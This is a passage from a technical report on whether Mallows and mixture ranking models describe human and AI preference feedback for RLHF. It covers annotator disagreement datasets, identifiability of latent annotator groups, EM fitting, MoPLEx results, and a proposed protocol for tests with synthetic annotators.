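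The third prediction also has some support, though from a language model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers from different models. GPT-4 Turbo's choices generally became less consistent as the models got closer in quality, as random error around one order would produce. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent overall and did not show this pattern.

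The other argument comes from elections. In their guide to election experiments, Boehmer and colleagues welcome the Mallows model's popularity because its profiles cover much of the space of real elections. This space is a "map of elections", which places two profiles close together if few swaps separate them once their candidates and voters have been matched up. Mallows profiles form a line on this map from unanimity to complete disorder. But a real election can lie near a Mallows profile even if its voters don't follow the model, especially since the researcher can choose a different dispersion for each election.

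### Why elections and sport may be poor guides

Voters in an election judge the same few candidates, often after months of public debate. Boehmer and colleagues describe typical political elections as having at most 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters. In human feedback, each prompt has its own responses, and often only one person compares them.

Sports results come closer to a true order than rankings of poems about autumn do, because each race is a noisy measurement of the same abilities and poems have no equivalent measurement. The guide therefore lists Formula 1 and speed skating among the datasets that suit a search for ground truth.

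The alternatives in human feedback also tend to be more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the responses had an average similarity above 0.8, while unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When two responses make the same points, annotators may choose by length or layout, and their tastes in these may differ.

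How often a Condorcet winner exists varies with the kind of vote. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Ties and chance cycles in polls with few voters may explain part of the difference. Still, a researcher who looked only at the council elections would greatly underestimate how often a Condorcet winner is missing in the polls.

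### Datasets that record who answered

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, which links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 participants across 75 countries described their backgrounds and values, then wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four language models. They used a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 100.

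PRISM can show whether groups of people give different ratings on average. But only one person rated the responses to each prompt, so people, prompts and responses vary together. If Brazilian participants gave lower ratings than British ones, they might have different tastes or might have asked harder questions. *PLURAL* (2026) also criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily toward Western countries.

The Community Alignment dataset largely solves the first problem. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 shared prompts, at least ten people chose their favourite of four responses.

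Favourites alone are enough for a partial test of the Mallows model. In a Mallows model, each response's share of first places is φ times the share of the response above it in the central ranking. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the shares are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. No value of φ gives shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, so a prompt with that result would contradict the model if enough people had answered it. A Plackett-Luce model can match any set of first-choice shares, so favourites can never contradict it. Ten answers are too few to test a single prompt, so a researcher would have to combine many prompts. (This test is a proposal, not a published result.)

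### One peak in values, but not in rankings

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose one of four responses. For most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and a third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's default answer, which the researchers excluded from their main analysis.

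The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In every country the averages had a single peak, near "balanced", but many people were clearly on one side or the other. The peak is consistent with one central ranking but doesn't establish it. Someone who chose responses at random would also average about 0.5, so the peak doesn't show that most people prefer balanced answers. Even a population whose values do have one peak need not follow a Mallows model.

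To see why, suppose people's values lie on a line from traditional (T) through balanced (M) to secular (S), and everyone prefers responses closer to their own position. Say that 30% rank the responses T, M, S; 25% M, T, S; 25% M, S, T; and 20% S, M, T. The majority order is M, T, S, with no cycle. A Mallows model with that centre gives the same probability to S, M, T and T, S, M, because both are two swaps away. But 20% of people hold the first ranking and nobody holds the second, since nobody ranks the balanced response last. (The example is original.)

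Social choice researchers call such preferences single-peaked. They never produce a cycle of three strict majorities, so finding no cycles is weak evidence for a Mallows model.

### Responses that hide disagreement

A dataset can also make people look more alike than they are. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on the survey prompts and found that the models' English answers were almost always secular and favoured self-expression over security. On average, a set of four sampled responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time, and annotators can't show that they disagree about tradition when every response is secular.

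To check whether this affected training, the researchers had an AI judge relabel the PRISM responses according to one value at a time, then trained models on the labels with four methods. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones only about as often as chance. When the researchers instead had a single model write four responses representing diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%.

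A Mallows model that fits a feedback dataset well would describe how people choose among the particular responses in that dataset. The same people might split into several groups if the responses differed more.

### Many labels for the same responses

Jiang and colleagues collected an unusually large number of judgments per item on open-ended prompts. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses, which gave 12,500 comparisons. The researchers also collected 25 ratings for each of 15 responses per prompt, or 18,750 ratings in total.

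People often disagreed, by widely varying amounts. For some pairs, the answers were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The Mallows model can account for some of this variation if each prompt has its own dispersion, as in the work of Chen and colleagues. However, dispersion only describes how much people disagree, not whether the same people take the same side each time. The study measured disagreement pair by pair and did not test for a shared order or for cycles.

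Six reward models also matched average human ratings less well on the responses that divided people most. This fits the idea that a single score works badly when tastes differ, but it doesn't prove it, because any predictor would correlate less well with the average ratings of the divisive responses if those averages were also close together.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They used MultiPref, which has four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

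These rates alone don't contradict the Mallows model, because random mistakes could also produce them. The reasons for the disagreements are better evidence. The researchers examined samples of diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
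| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Disagreements over mistakes in a response come closest to fitting the Mallows model, because an annotator can miss a mistake, but they are a minority of cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

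The strength of the preferences also suggests that disagreement isn't just small errors in comparing nearly equal responses. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Small errors should rarely produce strong preferences in both directions.

However, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the prompts and responses, not by following individual annotators. A person who chose a short answer once may not do so consistently. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

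### Different people or an ambiguous task?

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, such as an ambiguous text; the task, such as unclear instructions; and the annotators, including their backgrounds, preferences and errors. It also notes that these sources interact, since people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text differently.

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Each is a good answer to one reading of the prompt. Rankings of such responses could have two centres, one per reading, even if the annotators don't fall into two groups, because the same annotator might choose the other reading next week.

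Comparing groups on the same prompt helps separate the two explanations. Suppose annotators split 50–50 overall. If the task is ambiguous in the same way for everyone, French and Indian annotators should each split about 50–50, whereas if tastes differ by country, one group might split 90–10 and the other 10–90. Small samples are unreliable here too. With five annotators from each country and no real difference between the countries, the shares choosing a given option would still differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time.

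Asking annotators the same question twice helps isolate their persistent disagreement, even when nothing is known about their backgrounds. The measure is the rate at which two different annotators disagree about a pair, minus the rate at which one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that this difference equals twice the variance, across annotators, of their probability of choosing the first response.

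When 60% of the answers on a pair favour A, two random annotators disagree 48% of the time, whatever the cause. If every annotator chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, one person's two answers also differ 48% of the time, so none of the disagreement is persistent. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, nobody changes their answer, so all of the disagreement is persistent. The method assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh the second time rather than repeating their first answer from memory.

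Persistent disagreement still doesn't prove that annotators form groups, because each might have stable tastes unrelated to anyone else's. A group exists only if people who agree on some comparisons also tend to agree on others, and checking this requires several answers from each person.

### Cycles in human votes

Majority cycles would be direct evidence against a single Mallows model, but they are hard to interpret. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports one in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The cycle involves three small early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. Chatbot Arena has many models, so one such cycle could easily occur by chance. Different pairs of models also answered different prompts, so the cycle may not reflect how people would rank the same answers.

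Chance cycles are almost certain when a few people rank many responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a fixed number of annotators (at least three), the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This holds for uniformly random rankings and for a form of the Plackett-Luce model, even though a large enough sample of annotators from that model would produce no cycles. A cycle is therefore evidence against a single central ranking only if every pair has enough votes to rule out chance.

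### The sortition study

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, from February 2026, fitted a Mallows model to 15,000 complete rankings. A language model produced the rankings, so the paper does not provide the missing test on human feedback.

The researchers compared five versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the first on feedback from 1,394 PRISM participants and the second on the same feedback, weighted to make it more representative. They trained the third only on feedback from a panel of 145 participants, chosen by sortition (a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies) to match the US population. The fourth was trained on feedback from PRISM's own US sample. The fifth was the base model, without any of this training.

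All five models answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different random order each time. The fitted central ranking, from first to last, was panel, US sample, weighted feedback, all feedback, base model.

The study does provide indirect evidence on the fourth prediction. The version trained on the panel's feedback beat the version trained on everyone's feedback in 61.8% of comparisons, which suggests it matters who the annotators are. Training another version on feedback from a randomly chosen panel of 145 would show how much of the difference came from demographics.

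### Why a stable centre is not a good fit

All 1,000 refits gave the same central ranking, which shows that there were enough rankings to identify the best-fitting centre. It does not show that the model fits well, because a model that fits badly can also have a stable centre.

The study's own figures show that the fit was poor. The estimated dispersion corresponds to a φ of about 0.80, as an earlier section explained. A Mallows model with that φ implies a specific win rate for every pair, and so do the Bradley-Terry scores that the researchers fitted separately. (The predictions below are original calculations from the published estimates.)

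| Pair | Places apart | Actual win rate (95% interval) | Mallows | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel over US sample | 1 | 57.6% (56.1–59.2) | 55.5% | 57.0% |
| Weighted over all feedback | 1 | 52.0% (50.6–53.4) | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| Panel over all feedback | 3 | 61.8% (60.2–63.4) | 62.5% | 61.2% |

Under the Mallows model, the first two win rates must be equal because both pairs are neighbours in the central ranking. The actual rates differ by more than five percentage points, and the Mallows prediction lies outside both intervals. The Bradley-Terry predictions all lie inside their intervals, though that model has an advantage because it can give each pair of neighbours a different gap.

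A larger problem is that the 15,000 rankings were not independent draws from one distribution. Two rankings of the same five answers disagreed on an average of about 1.1 of the 10 pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.776), while two independent draws from the fitted Mallows model would disagree on about 4.8. GPT-5.2 was therefore fairly consistent about each question, and most of the variation came from different models doing well on different questions. So the fitted dispersion mainly measures differences between questions, not disagreement between judges.

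### What a goodness-of-fit test would add

A goodness-of-fit test compares the data with what the fitted model predicts. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020) traces the approach for ranking models to a 1983 paper by Cohen and Mallows. With fewer than five items and a large sample, researchers can compare how often each ranking occurs with how often the model predicts it will.

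Suppose 60% of annotators follow a Mallows model centred on A, B, C, and 40% follow one centred on B, C, A, both with φ = 0.1. If a researcher fits a single Mallows model, more than 99.9% of samples of 1,000 annotators will give the centre A, B, C. The best-fitting φ is about 0.51. The table shows the average number of annotators with each ranking. (These are original calculations.)

| Ranking | Annotators, of 1,000 | Predicted by one Mallows model |
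|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 495 | 377 |
| A, C, B | 49 | 191 |
| B, A, C | 82 | 191 |
| B, C, A | 333 | 96 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 96 |
| C, B, A | 33 | 49 |

The central ranking is stable, but the model fits the data badly. The standard chi-squared statistic, which sums the squared differences between observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count, is about 870. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. In the table, more than three times as many people hold the ranking B, C, A as the model predicts. The fitted φ is also misleading, because it makes two groups with firm but conflicting opinions look like one group of careless annotators.

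With more items, most rankings occur rarely or never, which makes the simple test unreliable. Cohen and Mallows suggested grouping the rankings by a meaningful feature, such as which item comes first. Grouping would be unnecessary for the sortition data. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and keeping one ranking per question would leave 3,000 rankings that are closer to independent. The fitted model would then predict at least seven occurrences of every ranking, enough for a chi-squared test.

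*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also reports the probability that the fitted model assigns to held-out rankings. This guards against overfitting, but the number means little unless another model is scored on the same rankings.

### Several orderings in one language model

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators, so it also matters whether one ranking describes a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked each of seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on ethical dilemmas. The researchers varied the wording and presented each pair in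 both orders.

They then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, which a single Mallows or Plackett-Luce model always satisfies. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large to be sampling noise around a single ranking. The violations remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models that also allowed for some purely random choices. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

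Several orderings need not represent several sets of values. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so the gap reflects confusion about the city rather than different values. The mixture also doesn't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for three of the four tasks, although its choices violated transitivity in all of them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from random errors that are correlated across items.

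When the same mixture was fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, one ordering, which mainly favours children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons. A second, which favours law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third for the remaining 15%. This is evidence against a single central ranking for human moral judgments. But the percentages are shares of comparisons, so they don't show that 26% of people consistently hold the second view.

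AI judges also differ in how consistent they are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles among answers to the same question in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. AI simulators also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for human labels when this happens. These simulation errors contradict the fourth prediction because they depend on who the annotator is. An experimenter who replaced people with a language model could therefore find groups that reflect the simulator's mistakes.

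### When there is no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels do not express a preference at all, which is a more basic objection to using either one central ranking or several. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and often construct an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

They looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They paired ratings that the same person had given to very similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

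In PRISM, some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent cases and judged that 57% showed no real preference and 32% showed a preference constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to cases already known to be inconsistent, not to all labels.

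In PluriHarms, ratings varied with the wording of the prompt. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a prompt asking for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another that asked for the same thing in different technical language. Across all prompt pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The Mallows model describes random inconsistency well enough, because it assumes that rankings vary randomly around a central ranking. It handles sensitivity to wording less well. If a person's ranking depends on how the prompt is phrased, the fitted central ranking reflects the phrasing as much as the person's preferences. Adding more central rankings doesn't solve this, because two phrasings could appear in a mixture model as two groups of people.

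In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of this may come from the scale, because if most prompts deserve a score near the maximum of 100, random errors will mostly lower it.

Background and personality explained little of the difference between consistent and inconsistent annotators, so a developer could not screen out the inconsistent ones using demographics or a personality questionnaire. Asking the same questions again could identify them, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them or giving their answers less weight would produce a better reward model.

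## Can hidden groups of annotators be recovered from their feedback?

If one central ranking does not describe a population of annotators, an experimenter can model it as a mixture of groups. A realistic simulation then requires knowing how many groups there are, how large each one is and what it prefers. Feedback datasets rarely include this information, so an algorithm has to infer it from the labels. Nobody can check the result when the true groups are unknown, but experimenters can test the algorithm on synthetic annotators, whose groups they set themselves. The evidence so far suggests that long rankings, or several answers from each person, can reveal groups, but that separate pairwise labels usually contain too little information.

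### Populations that look the same

A mixture is identifiable if no other mixture of the same kind produces the same distribution of data. Swapping the names of two groups does not count as a different mixture. When a mixture is not identifiable, more data of the same type cannot reveal its groups.

*MoPLEx*, which appeared in August 2026, illustrates the problem with two populations. Each consists of two equal groups whose members all agree:

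| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| Other half | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D |

If annotators see only A, C and D, then in both populations half of them rank the responses A, C, D and half rank them A, D, C. The two populations also give identical results for every other set of three responses and for all six pairs. Complete rankings distinguish the populations, because A, B, C, D occurs only in the first.

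Shorter rankings show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer C to D, but not whether the same people hold both preferences. Asking for a favourite doesn't help, since both populations split evenly between A and B when choosing from the full list. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) describes the same obstacle in data on people's favourites. The groups can't be recovered uniquely when certain pairs of rankings are present, and such pairs are likely to occur even if each group's ranking is random.

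### How long do the rankings have to be?

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce groups is not identifiable when the number of responses m is at most 2k − 1. Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying four groups requires at least eight.

Their proof gives every response except one the same weight, so a ranking's probability depends only on where the remaining response lands. This leaves so few probabilities to match that two different mixtures can match them all. The following example uses their construction, with original numbers:

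| | Share of annotators | Weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Population 2 | 20% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| | 80% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

In both populations, A comes first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six rankings is equally common in both populations. Yet both groups in Population 1 like A best, while a fifth of the annotators in Population 2 belong to a group that likes A least. Because the rankings are equally common, a developer could not tell whether that minority exists, even with a million complete rankings.

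When there are only two responses, pairwise labels cannot identify a Plackett-Luce mixture of two or more groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that this remains true for any number of responses if annotators only compare pairs.

However, these worst-case results show only that some mixtures have look-alikes. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise labels on five or more responses identify almost every mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups. A mixture with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being an exception.

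Counting the unknowns helps explain why five responses are needed. With two groups, the unknowns are each group's relative weight for every response after the first, plus the share of annotators who belong to the first group. Four responses give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairwise results, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 results. Zhang and colleagues show that four responses are enough if annotators instead pick a favourite from each set of three.

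Longer rankings do much better. For complete rankings of six or more responses, Zhao and colleagues prove that almost every mixture is identifiable if the number of groups is at most the factorial of (m − 2)/2, rounded down before taking the factorial. That allows 2 groups with six responses, 6 with eight and 24 with ten. For two groups, Zhao and Xia remove even the rare exceptions if annotators rank every set of four responses, or pick favourites from every set of two, three and four. (The unanimous groups in the four-response example fall outside this theorem, because it requires every response to have a positive weight.)

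A typical prompt in human feedback has only two responses, so the data show only the share of annotators who prefer one response over the other, which is too little to determine three unknowns. An algorithm can therefore find groups only by combining prompts and assuming that each group judges similar texts in similar ways.

Researchers can easily overlook this problem because an algorithm returns groups even when other groups would fit the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues point to a 2008 study that fitted four groups to Irish ballots with five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Neither of Zhao and colleagues' positive results covers four groups with five candidates, so different blocs might fit the ballots just as well.

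### Expectation-maximization

The usual method for fitting a mixture is expectation-maximization (EM). The experimenter chooses the number of groups and gives each one a starting share and starting weights. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For each ranking, multiply its probability under each group's weights by that group's share. Divide each result by their total to get the probability that the ranking came from that group.
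2. Set each group's new share to the average of its probabilities over all the rankings.
3. Refit each group's weights to all the rankings, counting each ranking in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.

Take the earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A). Start with two equal groups, one with weights 4, 2, 1 for A, B, C and the other with weights 1, 4, 2. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.381 in the first group and 0.095 in the second, so it belongs to the first with probability 80%. For B, C, A, that probability is 13%. The first group's new share is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.13)/5, or 53%. A second round gives about 57%, and later rounds approach 60%. (These are original calculations.)

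EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that isn't the best. With data from the two look-alike populations of three responses, it could end at either, depending on where it starts. Zhao and Xia add that EM is often slow, and that it is unclear whether its estimates approach the truth as the data grow. For two groups, they instead choose the weights that best reproduce selected frequencies in the data, and they prove that these estimates do approach the truth.

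### Mixtures fitted to pairwise labels

Several methods for language models nevertheless fit mixtures of Bradley-Terry models to pairwise labels. MaxMin-RLHF assigns each label entirely to one group, then trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. EM-DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), uses EM to infer the groups and trains a separate language model for each. According to An and Du, Chidambaram et al. argue that pairwise labels can make groups impossible to separate by any analysis, and recommend collecting three-way preferences.

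In *MiCRo*, the groups' shares depend on the prompt. To test the model, the researchers mixed pairwise labels based on different criteria, such as humour and factual accuracy, without giving the model the criterion used for each label. They then tested each of the model's scoring functions on every criterion. With the best function for each criterion, accuracy averaged 92% on one dataset and 81% on another, relative improvements of 40% and 7% over a single reward model.

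This shows that pairwise labels can produce specialized scoring functions. But choosing the best function for each criterion requires knowing the criteria, so the test doesn't show that the model can identify which labels came from which group. A second stage used 50 labelled examples per criterion to learn to choose between the functions based on descriptions of what the user wanted. It beat a single reward model by a wide margin on the first dataset (82% against 66%) but only slightly on the second (78% against 76%).

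### What MoPLEx found

*MoPLEx* fits its Plackett-Luce mixture with EM, using a language model with a separate set of added parameters for each group. In its synthetic test, each response was a list of numbers, one for each group, and each group ranked the responses by its own number. The test covered two to four groups and rankings of two to eight responses, and measured how often the model assigned a ranking to the right group.

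With three or four groups, the model did little better than random guessing from pairwise labels, even with 100,000 of them, but it recovered the groups from longer rankings. Part of the difficulty is that different groups often give the same answer to a pair, which makes individual labels hard to assign. If the groups' numbers are unrelated, then by this report's own calculation, a method that knew every group's preferences would assign about 58% of pairwise labels correctly with three groups and 47% with four. The actual results were close to 33% and 25%, so the model had also failed to learn what the groups preferred.

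The researchers then used two datasets with known groups. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses by four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They kept only examples on which the criteria gave different rankings. From PERSONA, they took pairwise labels from 12 simulated profiles that differed in age, sex and race. The table shows the share of rankings that each method assigned to the right group:

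| Method | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | PERSONA, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| *MiCRo* | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| *MoPLEx* | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Random guessing would give about 25% and 8%, or somewhat more because the evaluation uses the most favourable matching of fitted groups to true ones. The three pairwise methods therefore recovered almost no information about the groups in UltraFeedback. However, these groups are criteria and simulated profiles, so the results are not evidence that real annotators form groups or that the algorithm would find them.

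### Can added responses replace missing rankings?

Four responses are too few to guarantee that four groups are identifiable, and two responses are far too few for 12 groups. *MoPLEx* therefore has the base language model write extra responses and places them below all the ranked ones, in no particular order. To justify this placement, the researchers scored the extra responses with models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. Over 81% scored below the ranked responses, and none reached the top two, so the placement is wrong for up to a fifth of the extra responses. *MoPLEx* acknowledges this as a limitation.

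A more basic problem is that the added responses contain no new information about the annotators. If two populations produce the same short rankings, adding the same responses to the bottom of every ranking leaves them just as hard to tell apart. *MoPLEx* includes a proof that the longer rankings make the groups identifiable, but the proof uses how often each group ranks an added response first. In the actual training data, this never happens. (This objection is original.)

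The added responses might still help training by limiting which scores fit the data. On UltraFeedback, the full method ordered 75.0% of response pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% without the added responses and 65.5% with a single group. Results varied by about three percentage points between runs. The pairwise mixtures scored only 58% to 61%, so most of the full method's advantage over them remained without the added responses. The evaluation used each test ranking to infer its group before predicting the order of that same ranking, which favours any mixture over a single model.

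The PERSONA result needs another explanation. A pairwise label has only two possible values, so for a given pair of responses a method can correctly identify at most two of the 12 profiles. If the text contained no clues to the profile, accuracy could not be much above 2 in 12, or 17%. An accuracy of 57.1% means that the method probably recognized differences in the prompts or responses that went with each profile, which is not the same as inferring a group from its choices. (The limit is an original calculation.)

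### What is proved about Mallows mixtures

Theoretical results are more encouraging for Mallows groups, at least with complete rankings. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2014 that mixtures of two Mallows models are identifiable. Liu and Moitra extended this in 2018 to any fixed number of groups, with a polynomial-time algorithm. Chierichetti and colleagues covered arbitrary numbers of groups under added conditions, such as central rankings that are far enough apart.

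A Mallows mixture has fewer parameters than a Plackett-Luce mixture because it does not need a weight for every response in every group. However, it assumes that disagreement within each group follows the Mallows formula. *MoPLEx* describes a version of its algorithm for Mallows groups that uses a different distance, but reports no results for that version.

Identifying the groups is also easier than identifying their members. In the earlier 60/40 mixture, for example, the ranking B, A, C is one swap from both central rankings, so an annotator who submits it could belong to either group, even if the experimenter knows each group's distribution of rankings exactly.

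### Several answers from the same person

Complete rankings are informative partly because all the comparisons in a ranking come from one annotator. Short answers can provide the same kind of information if the dataset records who gave them. In the four-response example, asking each annotator to compare A with B and C with D is enough to distinguish the two populations. People who prefer A also prefer C in the first population, but prefer D in the second.

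The benefit remains when the annotators are noisy. Suppose each group in that example follows a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. The share who prefer A to C is now 76.2% in the first population and 75.2% in the second, and the shares for three other pairs differ by the same amount. An experimenter who knew that the data came from one of these two populations would need about 22,000 separate comparisons to identify which one with 95% reliability.

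If each annotator answers both questions instead, 56% of the first population choose either A and C or B and D, compared with 44% of the second. About 220 annotators, or 440 comparisons, are enough. (These are original calculations.) Separate labels may identify the groups in theory, but recording who gave each label reduces the data needed about fiftyfold here.

Several methods use the fact that some answers come from the same person. Lu and Boutilier fit Mallows mixtures to sets of comparisons, each from one person. *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* (2014) requires at least two comparisons per person and models each person's preferences as a blend of several shared rankings rather than assigning the person to one group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps each person's labels together, sorts people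 into clusters and trains a reward model for each cluster, because one person rarely provides enough labels for a separate model.

Repeating the same question also adds information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by average utility when every user may have different preferences. One comparison per person is not enough, as the earlier results on average utility showed.

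Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Limiting each estimated utility difference to the possible range before averaging can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². They avoid this by changing how the difference is estimated. If one model wins W of d repeated comparisons, they replace the usual log-odds, log(W/(d − W)), with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. The remaining bias then shrinks exponentially as d grows.

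Their method recovers average utility, which may be all a developer needs, without identifying any groups. Like the earlier measure of persistent disagreement, it assumes that people judge each repeat afresh. Existing data also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

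## How should a test with synthetic profiles be set up and reported?

The experimenter's choices in a test with synthetic profiles can determine the outcome before any training begins. The protocol below is a proposal, not an established method, and the figures in its example were calculated for this report.

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Decide what a correct result would be. To test whether a model recovers a truth, give all annotators one central ranking and score the model against it. To test whether it follows majorities, mix groups with different central rankings and score it against the majority order. To test for average utility, assign utilities too. An experimenter who picks the target afterwards can pick the verdict.
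2. Fix the number of responses and annotators. With six responses, a computer can check all 720 rankings and find the exact Kemeny result. There should be enough annotators for the sample's majorities to match the population's most of the time.
3. Set norm-φ (disagreement as a share of its level in random rankings), the group sizes and the central rankings together. Then calculate the winner under each voting rule before training anything. Keep some settings where the rules agree, as controls.
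4. Choose which pairs annotators compare and how many labels each pair gets. Begin with every annotator labelling every pair, because theory gives an exact prediction for that case. Then change one thing at a time, for example by keeping a single label per pair.
5. Fit a free score for each response. With complete labels, these scores must reproduce the sample's Borda order, so a mismatch points to a bug or unfinished training.
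6. Train a neural reward model on the same labels. Any new difference comes from the network or its training, not from the voting rule.
7. Calculate the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny results for each sampled profile as well as for the population. Comparing the sample with the population shows the effect of sampling, and comparing the network with the free scores shows the effect of the network.
8. Repeat everything with new annotators and new training seeds, and report how often each response comes first, along with the swap distance to each rule's ranking.

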